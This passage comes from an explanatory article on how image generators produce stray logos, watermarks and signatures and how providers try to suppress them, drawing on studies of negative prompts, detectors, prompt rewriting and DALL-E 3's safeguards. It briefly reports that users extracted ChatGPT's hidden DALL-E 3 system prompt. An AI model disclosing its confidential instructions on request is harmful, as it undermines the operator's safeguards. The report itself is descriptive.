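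However, this was an unusually hard test. The researchers kept a prompt only if FLUX.1-dev had already drawn a recognisable brand for it, and in their original design a third of the prompts named the brand. A prompt that asks for a BMW and then forbids the brand contradicts itself. Many prompts also listed the product's distinctive features, so a model that removed the badge but kept the grille might get no credit. The results are good evidence that a few words at the end can't override a prompt that names or strongly suggests a brand, but weaker evidence about prompts that just ask for a laptop.

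The prompts in *What's Pulling the Strings?* are closer to that ordinary case. Adding "without brand" to the laptop prompt raised the share of pictures with a clear logo from 11.9% to 59.4% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 24.4% to 59.4% on FLUX.1. With 160 pictures in each group, these increases are too large to be chance. But the same words lowered the share for cola on SDXL from 40.6% to 20.6%, and for laptops on Midjourney from 85% to 55%, though each Midjourney figure comes from only 20 pictures.

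The researchers also tried the opposite instruction, "with brand". On Stable Diffusion 3, it gave logos on 66.9% of laptops, hardly more than the 59.4% for "without brand". For cola, both instructions instead made logos rarer. The plain prompt gave logos on 73.8% of pictures, "with brand" on 3.1%, and "without brand" on none. Adding the word "brand" changed the pictures drastically for both products, but it made little difference whether "with" or "without" came before it.

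This also resolves an apparent conflict with Gautam and colleagues, who found practically no cases where a thing appeared only when the prompt forbade it. They compared a prompt that forbids an ambulance with one that asks for an ambulance, so both mention it, whereas the plain laptop prompt doesn't mention brands at all. If mentioning a logo makes it appear, forbidding it will look harmful only when compared with a prompt that doesn't mention it. That is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to add "no logo" to a prompt.

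Averages hide much of this variation. Over the 13 products for which the paper gives rates, "without brand" raised the average for the five open models from 6.4% to 7.0%. It lowered the average from 15% to 8% on Midjourney, but raised it from 16% to 29% on TongYiWangXiang, where the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese. A provider therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

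The *CIDER* test used 220 prompts on four models: SDXL, FLUX.1, Google's Imagen 4 and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. Of these, 100 targeted a single brand and 120 combined several subjects likely to produce logos, such as a red supercar outside a fast food restaurant. The researchers left out DALL-E because its filters often removed branded content before they could study it.

For each picture, a vision-language model lists the brands it finds, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. The researchers sort these from highest to lowest (s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on) and calculate a Brand Neutrality Score:

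score = 100 · exp(−0.75 · (s₁ + 0.9 · s₂ + 0.81 · s₃ + …))

A picture without brands scores 100. One brand that the judge is certain of lowers the score to 47, and two lower it to 24. The researchers wanted a prominent logo to count for more than several peripheral ones, but the formula uses the judge's confidence, not the logo's size, so a tiny but unmistakable Apple logo on a laptop lid lowers the score as much as a huge one on a billboard.

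Adding "no logo" and similar keywords improved the score by 6.0% on FLUX.1, 19.9% on SDXL, 29.7% on Seedream and 30.5% on Imagen 4. These are relative gains from starting scores of around 30 out of 100, so the absolute gains were between 2 and 9 points.

Once we compare the studies on the two models that they share, most of the disagreement disappears.

| Study | Measure | SDXL, before and after | FLUX.1, before and after |
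|---|---|---|---|
| *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* | Brand presence (lower is better) | 58.4% → 57.8% | 74.7% → 73.2% |
| *What's Pulling the Strings?* | Clear logos, average of 13 products (lower is better) | 4.8% → 3.6% | 19.1% → 19.9% |
| *CIDER* | Neutrality score (higher is better) | 32.4 → 38.8 | 31.8 → 33.7 |

On FLUX.1, the instruction had almost no effect in any of the three studies. On SDXL, it helped a little in two of them and hardly at all on the UNBRANDING prompts, which most strongly suggest a brand. *CIDER*'s largest gains came from Imagen 4 and Seedream, which the other two studies did not test. These models may have followed the instruction better, since some models seem to handle negation better than others. The gains may instead have come from a commercial service rewording the request before the image model received it.

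### Describing something else instead

*CIDER*'s own method instead identifies the brand the model has drawn and then prompts for something else in its place. It first generates a picture from the user's prompt. One detector looks for logos, and another compares the picture with a collection of images that represent brand styles, such as Disney's castles. If either finds a match, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) breaks the branded element down into visual features and suggests alternatives of the same general kind. For an Apple laptop, these might be a dark wooden lid or a geometric pattern.

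The system then ranks each suggestion a with a second formula:

S(a) = w · (1 − cos(a, f)) + (1 − w) · cos(a, c)

Here f is the branded feature, c is the main subject of the prompt, and cos is the similarity between two pieces of text, as measured by CLIP. The first term rewards distance from the brand, and the second rewards staying on the subject. The researchers set w to 0.4. At lower values, the system tended to swap one brand for another. At higher values, its suggestions were incoherent, and the image model drew the brand it would have drawn without them. The system adds the best suggestions to the prompt, generates a new picture, and stores the suggestions for when the same brands turn up again.

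This raised the neutrality score by 46.0% on FLUX.1, 47.8% on Imagen 4, 59.9% on SDXL and 63.4% on Seedream, or by 14 to 19 points. The score was higher than with "no logo" on all four models. A standard measure of how attractive the pictures are fell by only 0.4% to 2.6%, and "no logo" lowered it more on three of the four models.

Describing what goes in the logo's place should work better than forbidding the logo. Captions describe what is in a picture, so a phrase like "dark wooden lid" corresponds to images in the training data. It also gives the model something to put where the logo would have gone, whereas "no logo" leaves that spot open and the model usually fills it with the logo.

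Gautam and colleagues provide some independent support. They compared negating with "no" or "not", as in "no streetlights", with using an opposite, as in "dirty" for "clean". FLUX.2 scored 0.058 with opposites and 0.027 with "no" or "not". The gap was larger for Qwen-Image, which scored 0.051 with opposites and 0.011 with "no" or "not". All of these scores are low, and the automatic scoring may detect some kinds of change better than others.

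*CIDER*'s own results suggest that not every substitute beats a ban. The paper also tested a version that skipped the ranking step and used the vision-language model's suggestions directly. This version did somewhat better than "no logo" on Imagen 4 and FLUX.1, slightly worse on SDXL (38.0 against 38.8) and clearly worse on Seedream (34.7 against 38.8). Most of the advantage on SDXL and Seedream therefore came from choosing a good substitute.

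The comparison was also biased towards *CIDER*. The researchers added "no logo" to the prompt before any picture existed, while *CIDER* used a generated picture to identify which brand to avoid. *CIDER* also got a second attempt, which will sometimes be free of logos by luck. The researchers did not test regenerating with the original prompt, which would have shown how much of the gain was luck. The same vision-language model both suggested the substitutes and listed the brands for the neutrality score, so both steps could miss a brand that it failed to recognise. The researchers did ask graduate students to choose the better pictures, and report that the students preferred *CIDER*'s.

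The main drawback is that somebody has to know what to replace. A user who sees an Apple logo can ask for a wooden lid next time. A provider that wants to automate this needs a detector to inspect each generated picture, and often has to generate another.

Even then, the best average score, on SDXL, was 51.78 out of 100. A brand-free picture scores 100 and no picture scores below zero, so at most 52% of the pictures were brand-free. If the rest each had two brands that the judge was sure of, the brand-free share was about 37%. If they each had one, it was about 9%.

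## Checking finished images for marks

*CIDER* needs a detector to find a logo before replacing it, and any output filter needs one too. The filter can miss an unwanted mark or wrongly flag a good picture. Most pictures have no unwanted mark, so the filter has far more chances to flag wrongly than to miss a mark. A detector that looks accurate in tests can therefore still block more good pictures than bad ones.

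### How detectors find marks

An object detector is a neural network that takes a picture and returns rectangles, each with a label such as "Nike logo" and a confidence score. The developer ignores any rectangle that scores below a chosen threshold. Developers train detectors on pictures on which people have already drawn the rectangles. *CIDER* uses a standard detector trained further on LogoDet-3K, a public collection of labelled logos. For *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, annotators checked 4,800 generated pictures, 400 for each of 12 brands, and drew rectangles around 4,370 logos, 1,303 pieces of brand lettering and 3,370 examples of trade dress. The researchers then trained a separate small detector for each brand with YOLO, a widely used design that needs little computing power.

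An object detector examines a picture region by region, so it can find a logo that covers only a tiny part of the picture. But it can find only the brands labelled in its training data. Adding a thirteenth brand to a detector trained on twelve would mean labelling several hundred more pictures.

Similarity search avoids the labelling. The provider runs reference pictures through a network such as CLIP, which turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, so the filter computes an embedding for each new picture and flags the picture if its embedding is close enough to a stored one. *CIDER*'s check for brand styles works this way. Adding a brand takes only a few more reference pictures. However, one embedding describes the whole picture, so the method is much better at detecting an overall style than a badge on a laptop lid.

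A provider can also show the picture to a vision-language model and ask which brands are in it. This needs no labelled boxes or reference pictures, because the model has learned a huge number of brands from the web, and the provider can change the rules by editing the question. This method usually takes more computing power per picture than the other two designs, and the models researchers have tested often list brands that aren't in the picture.

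### How often they are wrong

UNBRANDING compared its YOLO detectors with ten vision-language models on 2,400 generated pictures. Half showed one of 12 brands, and the other half came from generic prompts unrelated to any brand. Each vision-language model had to pick one of the 12 brands or answer "no brand". The table gives results for some of these models, using the wording of the question that worked best across all of them.

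| Detector | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO detectors | 54.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 90.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 90.8% | 19.4% |
| Ministral-3-14B-Instruct | 88.5% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 84.0% | 55.6% |

The researchers chose Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking as their judge and write that it had a significantly lower false alarm rate than YOLO, but their table shows a higher one. They also credit its success to the reasoning it does before answering, but the smaller Qwen model, which answers directly, did just as well with this wording. The wording made a large difference for some models. LLaVA-1.5-7b wrongly flagged 46.8% of the unbranded pictures with this wording, but 58.6% on average over the four wordings tested.

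We can't work out from these figures what share of the real marks each detector caught. If a model wrongly flags 21.28% of the unbranded half, it gets at least 10.64% of the whole set wrong, so its accuracy can't be higher than 89.36%, but the table lists 90.80%. For Gemma-3-4b the ceiling is about 72%, and the table lists 84%. The accuracy and false alarm columns must therefore use different pictures or different definitions. The paper defines the false alarm rate both as the share of unbranded pictures in which the model found a brand and as the share of cases in which it gave a brand label that the picture doesn't support, but neither definition makes the numbers fit.

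The YOLO detectors did well on the validation pictures, with a mean average precision of 0.85 out of 1 when a box counted as correct if it roughly matched the annotator's. But there were only 40 validation pictures per brand, and they came from the same pool as the training pictures. The detectors did badly on the new test, and the researchers' explanation was that they relied too much on overall colour and shape. A provider could easily overestimate a filter in the same way by testing it only on pictures like the ones it was trained with.

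Some of the vision-language models' apparent false alarms may be correct detections, since generic prompts often produce brands anyway and an annotator can miss a small logo. But the test was easier than real use, because the models chose from 12 famous brands and an output filter has to cope with thousands.

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran a more open test in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They gave 14 vision-language models 14,809 pictures, some from the web and some from Stable Diffusion 3, and asked whether each contained any recognisable character, celebrity or logo. The best model was right 67.7% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct, was 71.3%, compared with 63.5% for flagging every picture.

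From these scores and the reported number of pictures of each kind, we can calculate that the model found about 86% of the characters, celebrities and logos, and flagged about 48% of the pictures that should have been clean. The second figure is probably too high, because the annotators recorded whether a picture showed one particular target, such as Adidas, while the model looked for anything recognisable. If a picture from a search for Adidas showed a Nike shoe, the model would be right to flag it, but this would count as a false alarm.

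Both tests used open models. A provider could use a stronger one, but a larger model isn't necessarily better at this. The best model in Hoag and colleagues' test had 30 billion parameters and matched or beat a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family.

One likely cause of false alarms is that these models infer a brand name from a shape. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on logos without any letters and found that they reported text more than half the time. Accuracy on these logos ranged from 34% for LLaVA-1.6 to 47% for OpenAI's o3, compared with at least 99.5% on logos made only of text. Telling the models to extract only text that they could visually read didn't fix the problem.

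Some of these errors are harmless for a filter. A model that reports reading "McDonald's" when the image shows only the golden arches has still identified the right brand. But its explanation is unreliable evidence of what is in the picture, which matters if a provider wants to tell users why it withheld an image. The same tendency might also lead a model to mistake any round emblem for a famous badge, though Li and colleagues didn't test that.

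### A BMW without its badge

UNBRANDING also tested 99 generated pictures of BMWs with the round blue-and-white badge digitally painted out. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had identified every car as a BMW with the badge on, and it still did so from the grille and the car's outline once the badge was gone.

The task was easier because the list of possible answers contained only three car brands, so the model didn't have to distinguish a BMW from a Kia with a similar front. Still, 99 correct answers out of 99 is strong evidence that the model can recognise this brand from its trade dress alone.

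All 99 flags are correct if the provider wants to keep out trade dress, but they are false alarms if it only wants to keep out logos. In that second case, the filter would block a user for producing a car with no badge, which is exactly what the provider wanted. UNBRANDING asked the model to judge by both logos and trade dress. A provider could ask about logos only, but the model may have trouble separating the two, just as the models Li and colleagues tested had trouble separating a symbol from its name. If I were building such a filter, I would test it early on pictures like these 99.

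### Judging similarity as a court would

Recognising a brand doesn't settle whether a picture copies anything the law protects. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that judgment for copyright in *CopyJudge*. Their system follows a court test that separates a work's general idea from its particular expression and compares only the expression.

The system takes a generated picture and the copyrighted picture it may have copied. One vision-language model breaks both down into composition, themes, colours and other elements. A second model removes whatever copyright is unlikely to protect, such as common patterns and functional features. Three more models compare what remains, and each produces a similarity score between 0 and 1, a confidence level and an explanation. Each model then receives the others' answers and revises its score. This repeats for up to five rounds, stopping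 early if all the scores are within 0.1 of each other. A final model produces a verdict based on that discussion. The researchers used GPT-4o for every role and gave the scoring models some examples that people had already rated.

*CopyJudge* compares its method with several similarity measures. On 60 pictures based on cartoon characters, half of them copies, the method judged 55 correctly. The best similarity measure, PDF-Emb, judged 37 correctly, and comparing pixels directly did no better than guessing. The gap was much smaller on 60 pictures based on famous artworks, where *CopyJudge* judged 56 correctly and SSCD, another similarity measure, 54. This is probably because a copied painting usually keeps its composition, while a copied character appears in new poses and places. Logos vary in the same way, so the cartoon result is more relevant to marks.

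These were probably fairly easy cases, since the researchers hand-picked one copy and one non-copy from each of three image models for every character or artwork. On 4,000 more varied pairs that people had rated for similarity, *CopyJudge* was 75.7% accurate, slightly below PDF-Emb, which had trained on 36,000 pairs from the same collection. Only about 27% of the pairs seem to have counted as copies, judging by the scores of the measures that flagged nearly everything, so a system that never flagged anything would have been about 73% accurate. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers tuned their thresholds for F1 rather than accuracy, but it suggests that borderline cases remain hard.

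The courtroom procedure also added only 4.8 percentage points. On a sample of 200 pairs, a single GPT-4o model scored 73.7% without the procedure, and the full system scored 78.5%.

I doubt that *CopyJudge* could work as a general filter for stray marks. It needs a suspected original to compare against, and a prompt for a laptop on a café table doesn't identify which of a million logos to check. Each comparison can also take up to 18 calls to a large model. The legal question for a logo is usually about trade marks, where confusion about who made or approved a product can matter more than how much of a picture was copied. *CopyJudge* is better suited to rechecking the few pictures that a detector using less compute has already matched to a particular original.

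### How many good pictures a filter blocks

To show what these error rates would mean, I assume that a service generates 100,000 pictures and that the filter catches 95% of the marked ones. In the first two rows of the table, I also assume that 4% of the pictures have an unwanted mark, roughly what a Stability employee once estimated for architectural renders. In the last row, I assume that only 0.1% do.

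| Marked pictures | False alarm rate | Marked pictures stopped | Marked pictures delivered | Good pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21.28% | 3,800 | 200 | 20,429 |
| 4,000 | 1% | 3,800 | 200 | 960 |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 |

At the false alarm rate of UNBRANDING's chosen model, the filter blocks more than five unmarked pictures for every marked one it stops. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it stops about four marked pictures for every unmarked one it blocks, but only if marks are common. When one picture in a thousand has a mark, the same 1% detector blocks 999 unmarked pictures for every 95 marked ones it stops.

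So a filter gets less efficient as the model improves. If Stability cleaned its training data and the watermark became forty times rarer, as between the second and third rows, the filter would stop far fewer marks but block slightly more good pictures, because there would be more good pictures. To block no more good pictures than marked ones, it would then need a false alarm rate below about 0.095%, whereas the lowest rate in the UNBRANDING test was 14%.

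A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, so that the filter acts only when the detector is very confident. The filter then misses more marks, especially faint or distorted ones. Alternatively, the provider can block an image only when two detectors both flag it. If YOLO wrongly flags 14% of good pictures, Qwen wrongly flags 21%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly flag only about 3%. But the filter will also miss more real marks, since two detectors that each catch 95% will both catch only about 90%. Their mistakes are also probably related, since both could easily flag a car with a BMW-like grille.

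### Generating another picture

Blocking a good picture matters less if the service simply makes another one. Many users would never notice. To work out how well this does, let p be the share of generated pictures with a mark, h the share of those that the filter catches (the hit rate), and f the false alarm rate. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

- The picture has a mark and gets through, with probability p(1 − h).
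- The picture has no mark and gets through, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).
- The filter rejects the picture, and the service tries again with the same chances as before.

The user only ever receives a picture from one of the first two groups, so the marked share of delivered pictures is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With h = 0.95 and f = 0.01, this comes to 0.2% if the model puts a mark on 4% of its pictures, and 4.8% if it puts one on half of them. The service has to generate about 1.05 pictures per delivery in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

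The false alarm rate hardly affects the marked share. If we raise f to 21.28% and keep p at 4%, the marked share rises only from 0.21% to 0.26%, and the service generates about 1.3 pictures for each one it delivers. When the service regenerates blocked pictures, over-blocking seems to result in a moderate amount of extra computing.

The formula assumes that every attempt is an independent draw with the same chances, but errors on repeated attempts are correlated. Someone who asks for a sporty German saloon may get a car with a BMW-like grille every time. If the detector flags one such picture, it will probably flag the next, however often the service tries. The average user waits slightly longer, but for this user the service eventually has to give up or deliver a picture that it has flagged.

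Detectors miss the same kinds of mark repeatedly. Suppose a detector catches 95% of marks overall because it recognises nearly every famous logo, but it always misses the distorted banner of a small stock-photo site. If a prompt produces this banner half the time, about half of the pictures delivered for that prompt will still have it.

Marks also cluster on particular prompts. If 8% of prompts produce a mark half the time and the rest never do, the average is still 4%. But users with the affected prompts keep retrying until an image passes the filter, and 4.8% of them receive a marked one. Marked images then make up about 0.38% of all deliveries, nearly twice what the formula gives for a uniform 4%, and all of them go to that small group of users.

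This is a reason to change the prompt before trying again, as *CIDER* does. Regenerating with the same prompt doesn't change p. A prompt that describes a dark wooden laptop lid may lower p, and can also move the picture away from whatever set off the false alarm, but the user no longer gets quite what they asked for.

### What the picture can't tell the filter

Even a perfect detector would only report what is in the picture. It couldn't say whether the mark should be there.

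The simplest case is a logo that the user asked for. A student making a presentation about Nike may want the swoosh, and a designer at Nike's advertising agency will too. Their pictures could be identical to one made by somebody who plans to sell fake shoes. Giving the filter the prompt as well as the picture helps it separate requested logos from stray ones. (Hoag and colleagues withheld the prompt from their detector to avoid biasing it.) But the prompt doesn't prove that the designer works for Nike. For that, the provider would need other information, such as a business account with a list of approved brands.

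The prompt is less helpful if the user wants realism. A request for Times Square at night doesn't name any brand, but the place is full of illuminated advertisements, and a picture with blank billboards would look wrong. A strict filter would reject the most accurate attempts, and a service that kept regenerating would tend to deliver pictures with empty or illegible signs.

Parody is harder still. A cartoon of a laptop with a half-eaten pear on the lid works only if people think of Apple, so a detector that is better at recognising brands is more likely to block it. Hoag and colleagues asked their models to count any depiction of a logo, including partial, stylised and altered ones. They stress that their results do not measure legal risk. Their broad definition is sensible for measuring what image models produce, but a filter that used it would block most parodies.

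Brand owners' wishes can also depend on the scene. The UNBRANDING paper mentions the widely reported story that Apple doesn't let film villains use its products on screen. A filter that followed such preferences would have to allow an iPhone in a hero's hand but block it in a villain's.

Commercial services seem mostly to let logos through. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues sent 1,809 prompts about celebrities, characters and logos to eleven commercial image systems and three open models. The three strictest systems, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused only 1% to 2% of the logo prompts, compared with roughly 30% to 70% in the other categories. DALL-E 3, by contrast, refused 24% of the logo prompts, a higher share than in any other category.

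These prompts either named a brand or described its logo, so we can infer little from the results about how the services handle marks that nobody requested. We also can't tell which component acted, because the services' error codes refer only to content moderation. The low refusal rates make sense if the providers decided that most people who ask for a logo have a decent reason.

### Signatures

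Signature-like scrawls are the hardest marks to filter because there is usually nothing to match them against. A scrawl in the corner of a generated painting may not resemble any real person's signature, whereas a Getty banner still has a recognisable shape and colour even when its letters are garbled.

The best-known dispute about these marks concerned Lensa, a photo app from Prisma Labs. In late 2022 it added Magic Avatars, a feature that turned selfies into portraits in styles such as fantasy and anime. According to Prisma Labs, the app took a copy of Stable Diffusion, retrained it on 10 to 20 photos of the user, generated the portraits, and then deleted both the photos and the copy.

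On 6 December 2022 the artist and graphic designer Lauryn Ipsum posted cropped Lensa portraits on Twitter and wrote that "the mangled remains of an artist's signature is still visible" in all of them. Ipsum took this as a sign that the app had stolen from artists. Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Popular A.I. Photo App Lensa Stealing From Artists?* reported that another user posted a portrait and asked whether anyone recognised the signature and style.

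Prisma Labs replied the same day that the model learns connections between images and their descriptions, and that its outputs aren't exact replicas of any particular artwork. It's Nice That's *The creative community responds to Lensa AI, the “magic avatar” generator* (2022) quotes a spokesperson as later saying that the scrawls used no existing language, often had no letters at all, and did not "represent the remains of existing artists' signatures either". The company wrote in its FAQ that Stable Diffusion had learned that paintings often have signatures and was imitating them with fake letters, according to Artnet News.

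I think the company was probably right about where the scrawls came from. If thousands of artists sign differently in the lower corner, a model can learn to put a squiggle there without memorising any one signature. The Getty banner is the same kind of learned association, but its pattern is much more specific. The squiggle association also survived the retraining, which is unsurprising, since a handful of selfies wouldn't change how the model draws paintings. Stable Diffusion could still have memorised the signature of an artist whose work appeared very often in its training data, but nobody in these reports matched a scrawl to a real signature.

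The artists also had a point. Even when a generated signature belongs to no particular artist, the model could only have learned to add it from signed work, and most of the artists who made that work had neither agreed to its use nor been paid.

None of the detector designs handles such a scrawl well. Similarity search needs a reference and *CopyJudge* needs a suspected original, but neither exists here. A vision-language model can describe a scrawl, but the usual prompts lead it to ignore one. UNBRANDING's question would lead to the answer "no brand", and Hoag and colleagues told their models to answer "no" if something was too generic to name. Text-recognition software may also find nothing because, as the spokesperson said, there are often no letters to read.

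An object detector is the most promising option, since it could learn to recognise signature-like scrawls regardless of whose they are. Somebody would have to label several thousand examples. The detector would have to distinguish scrawls from the grass, twigs, loose hair and stray brushstrokes that turn up in the corners of paintings, so I expect many false alarms. It would also flag real signatures, for example when an illustrator uploads a signed drawing and asks the service to change the background.

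A service could instead crop or repaint the lower corners of every portrait, which needs no detector. This would damage some good pictures, but most users would probably be happy with the result. However, it would not address the artists' objection to the use of their work in training, and it would remove the scrawl, which was one of the few signs of that use that an ordinary user could see.

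## Rewriting the request: DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and its successors

In October 2023, OpenAI added the image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. Users typed a request to GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, which wrote the DALL-E 3 prompt for them. OpenAI did this partly to get better pictures, since a detailed prompt usually works better than a vague one. It also gave the company an easy way to remove things from a request before the image model could draw them.

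### The 2023 system

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes five safeguards around the model. ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt. Classifiers checked the user's messages, and blocklists covered terms in several categories. GPT-4 rewrote requests that passed these checks, and image classifiers could block the finished picture.

The rewriting rules told GPT-4 to describe branded objects generically, so a request for a can of Coca-Cola might become a request for a red soda can. GPT-4 also removed the names of public figures. In one of OpenAI's examples, a prompt for LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player as a jockey". For living artists, OpenAI added a refusal and a blocklist of names.

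The card doesn't include the system prompt that told GPT-4 all this, but users got the model to reveal it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the prompt told GPT-4 to translate every request into English and barred pictures of politicians and celebrities. It also restricted the names of artists who had lived in the last 100 years. Another version, which researchers later adapted for an experiment, set the cut-off at 1912. GPT-4 could name Van Gogh, but it had to replace Picasso's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the medium he worked in. If both versions are genuine, OpenAI changed the rule, which only required editing a sentence.

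OpenAI tested the whole system on public figures, using 500 prompts from early users that it knew were likely to produce one. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the output filter, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced a picture without one. The safeguards were clearly effective, but more than three in five of these prompts produced no picture. We can't tell how much the rewriting contributed, because OpenAI didn't report results with each safeguard switched off.

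There was no such test for logos. OpenAI did warn that some common objects are "strongly associated with branded or trademarked content", which the model might therefore draw to make a scene realistic. A rule about branded objects is easy to apply to a request for a MacBook, but a request for a laptop on a café table names no brand, so GPT-4 would have to infer that a logo was likely and specify a blank lid. OpenAI doesn't discuss stray watermarks or signatures in the card.

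OpenAI's classifier for sexual content often missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. The company pasted small offensive pictures into harmless ones and trained the classifier on the results. It also pasted harmless pictures into harmless ones, so that the classifier couldn't rely on signs of pasting. On 64 difficult test pictures, many with small offensive areas, this training raised the detection rate from 48.4% to 64.1%. Checking three separate crops of each picture raised it to 78.1%. A provider could train a detector in the same way to find small logos, such as one on a laptop lid.

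### What OpenAI kept

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explains that the generator could use everything GPT-4o had learned. OpenAI still refused to imitate living artists, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. But it allowed the styles of studios, and users made huge numbers of pictures resembling Studio Ghibli's animated films. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT sometimes blocked these requests anyway. It could also refuse on copyright grounds, as it did when asked for a Ghibli version of the Beatles' Abbey Road album cover, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update*.

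OpenAI's current image model is Images 2.6, from November 2026, but the latest system card for the series appears to be the one for Images 2.5, from September. The table compares that card with the one from 2023.

| Safeguard | DALL-E 3 (2023) | ChatGPT Images 2.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the request | Classifiers, blocklists and ChatGPT refusals | Policy checks by a language model, then a second check by a safety model |
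| Rewriting | GPT-4 removes names and makes branded objects generic | No mention |
| Checks on pictures | Classifiers for finished pictures | A safety model that reasons about uploaded and finished pictures |
| Living artists' styles | Refusal and blocklist | No mention |
| Copyright and trade marks | A short section | No mention |
| Stray watermarks and signatures | No mention | No mention |

The 2026 card uses the word "watermark" only for the invisible kind that labels a picture as AI-made. OpenAI may still have rules about brands and artists, since a system card doesn't have to list every safeguard. But a blanket rule to make branded objects generic would now interfere with uses OpenAI advertises for Images 2.6, which include animating brand mascots and keeping brand details consistent during editing.

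OpenAI still uses rewriting, but in a different form. It trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, from April 2026, to turn a request that breaks its rules into one that doesn't. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, such as violent or sexual ones, the standard mode produced one 22.0% of the time and the thinking mode 6.7% of the time.

The thinking mode generated forbidden pictures less often, but its safeguards caught only 87.5% of them, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode. Based on OpenAI's counts, the share of all generated pictures that were forbidden and got past every check was therefore almost the same, at 0.87% in the standard mode and 0.84% in the thinking mode. This is probably because rewriting fixes the obvious requests, most of which the filters would have caught anyway. So a provider can't estimate the combined effect of a rewriter and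 a filter by multiplying their separate success rates.

### Mario without his name

The most thorough public test of rewriting is in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It used 50 well-known film and game characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario. The characters' appearance varies from picture to picture, as that of logos does.

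One of their two measures, DETECT, is the number of characters, out of 50, that a judge model recognises in the generated pictures. The judge was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. On a sample of 200 pictures, its judgements matched the majority of six human raters 82.5% of the time.

The second measure, CONS, tests whether the picture still serves the request. For each character C, GPT-4 identified its general traits s(C), such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and the researchers checked these and corrected them where necessary. They then had another model estimate the probability that the answer to "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" is yes, and averaged this over all the characters:

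CONS = (1/50) · Σ P(yes | picture of C, s(C))

A score of about 0.75 is high, and 0.33 is low. Without this second measure, a system could get a perfect DETECT score by always returning the same unrelated picture.

Given only a character's name as the prompt, the open model Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the 50 characters recognisably. When the researchers changed one letter of the name at random, it drew only 8.

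But the model often produced a character even when the prompt didn't name it. "Videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. Very few captions contain both words, and most of the pictures with those captions probably show Mario, so the model learns to associate the words with him.

To find such words systematically, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 50 keywords about each character. They ranked the keywords in several ways, including by how similar the image model's text encoder found them to the character's name and by how often they appeared with the name in large collections of text. Counting in the captions of LAION-2B usually worked best. Five words chosen this way produced about 20 of the characters, compared with 21 for a 60-word description. Ordinary text collections worked less well, probably because image models learn from captions.

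DALL-E 3 blocked requests that named a character, but some descriptions without the name still produced one.

### Rewriting and negative prompts together

Luxi He and colleagues then tested fixes that leave the model unchanged. To rewrite requests, they gave GPT-4 a modified copy of the leaked DALL-E 3 system prompt, with instructions not to name or describe copyrighted characters and to describe a different character in detail instead. They also tried negative prompts. The table shows results for Playground v2.5, averaged over three runs, for requests that name the character.

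| Negative prompt | Characters, original request | CONS | Characters, rewritten request | CONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone roughly halved the number of characters, the best negative prompt alone removed about a third, and the two together removed 86%. The combination also worked on the other open image models, cutting the number from 33.0 to 1.7 on SDXL and from 33.7 to 2.0 on DeepFloyd IF. It was less effective on VideoFusion, a video model, where 11.3 of 28.3 characters remained.

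The two fixes probably work well together because GPT-4 removes the name "Mario", whose very strong association is hard for a negative prompt to counteract. The negative prompt can usually counteract the weaker hints that remain.

Using "copyrighted character" as a negative prompt didn't help. Captions seldom label anything as copyrighted, so the phrase doesn't clearly identify what the model should avoid. A provider trying to exclude a particular watermark might therefore do better with the agency's name than with the word "watermark", but the study didn't test that.

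To use the name, the service must first identify which character a request will produce. He and colleagues assumed that it could, and tested this assumption separately on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. A language model recognised 93.7% of the character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. A false alarm matters less here than with an output filter because the user still gets a picture, though it may leave out something they wanted.

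### Why a rewrite can leave the association in place

In the paper's example, GPT-4 rewrites "Mario" as a description of a fictional character from classic video games, a middle-aged Italian man with a bushy moustache, a red shirt and cap, and blue overalls. The description omits his name, but anybody who has played the games would recognise him, and an image model will probably still draw him.

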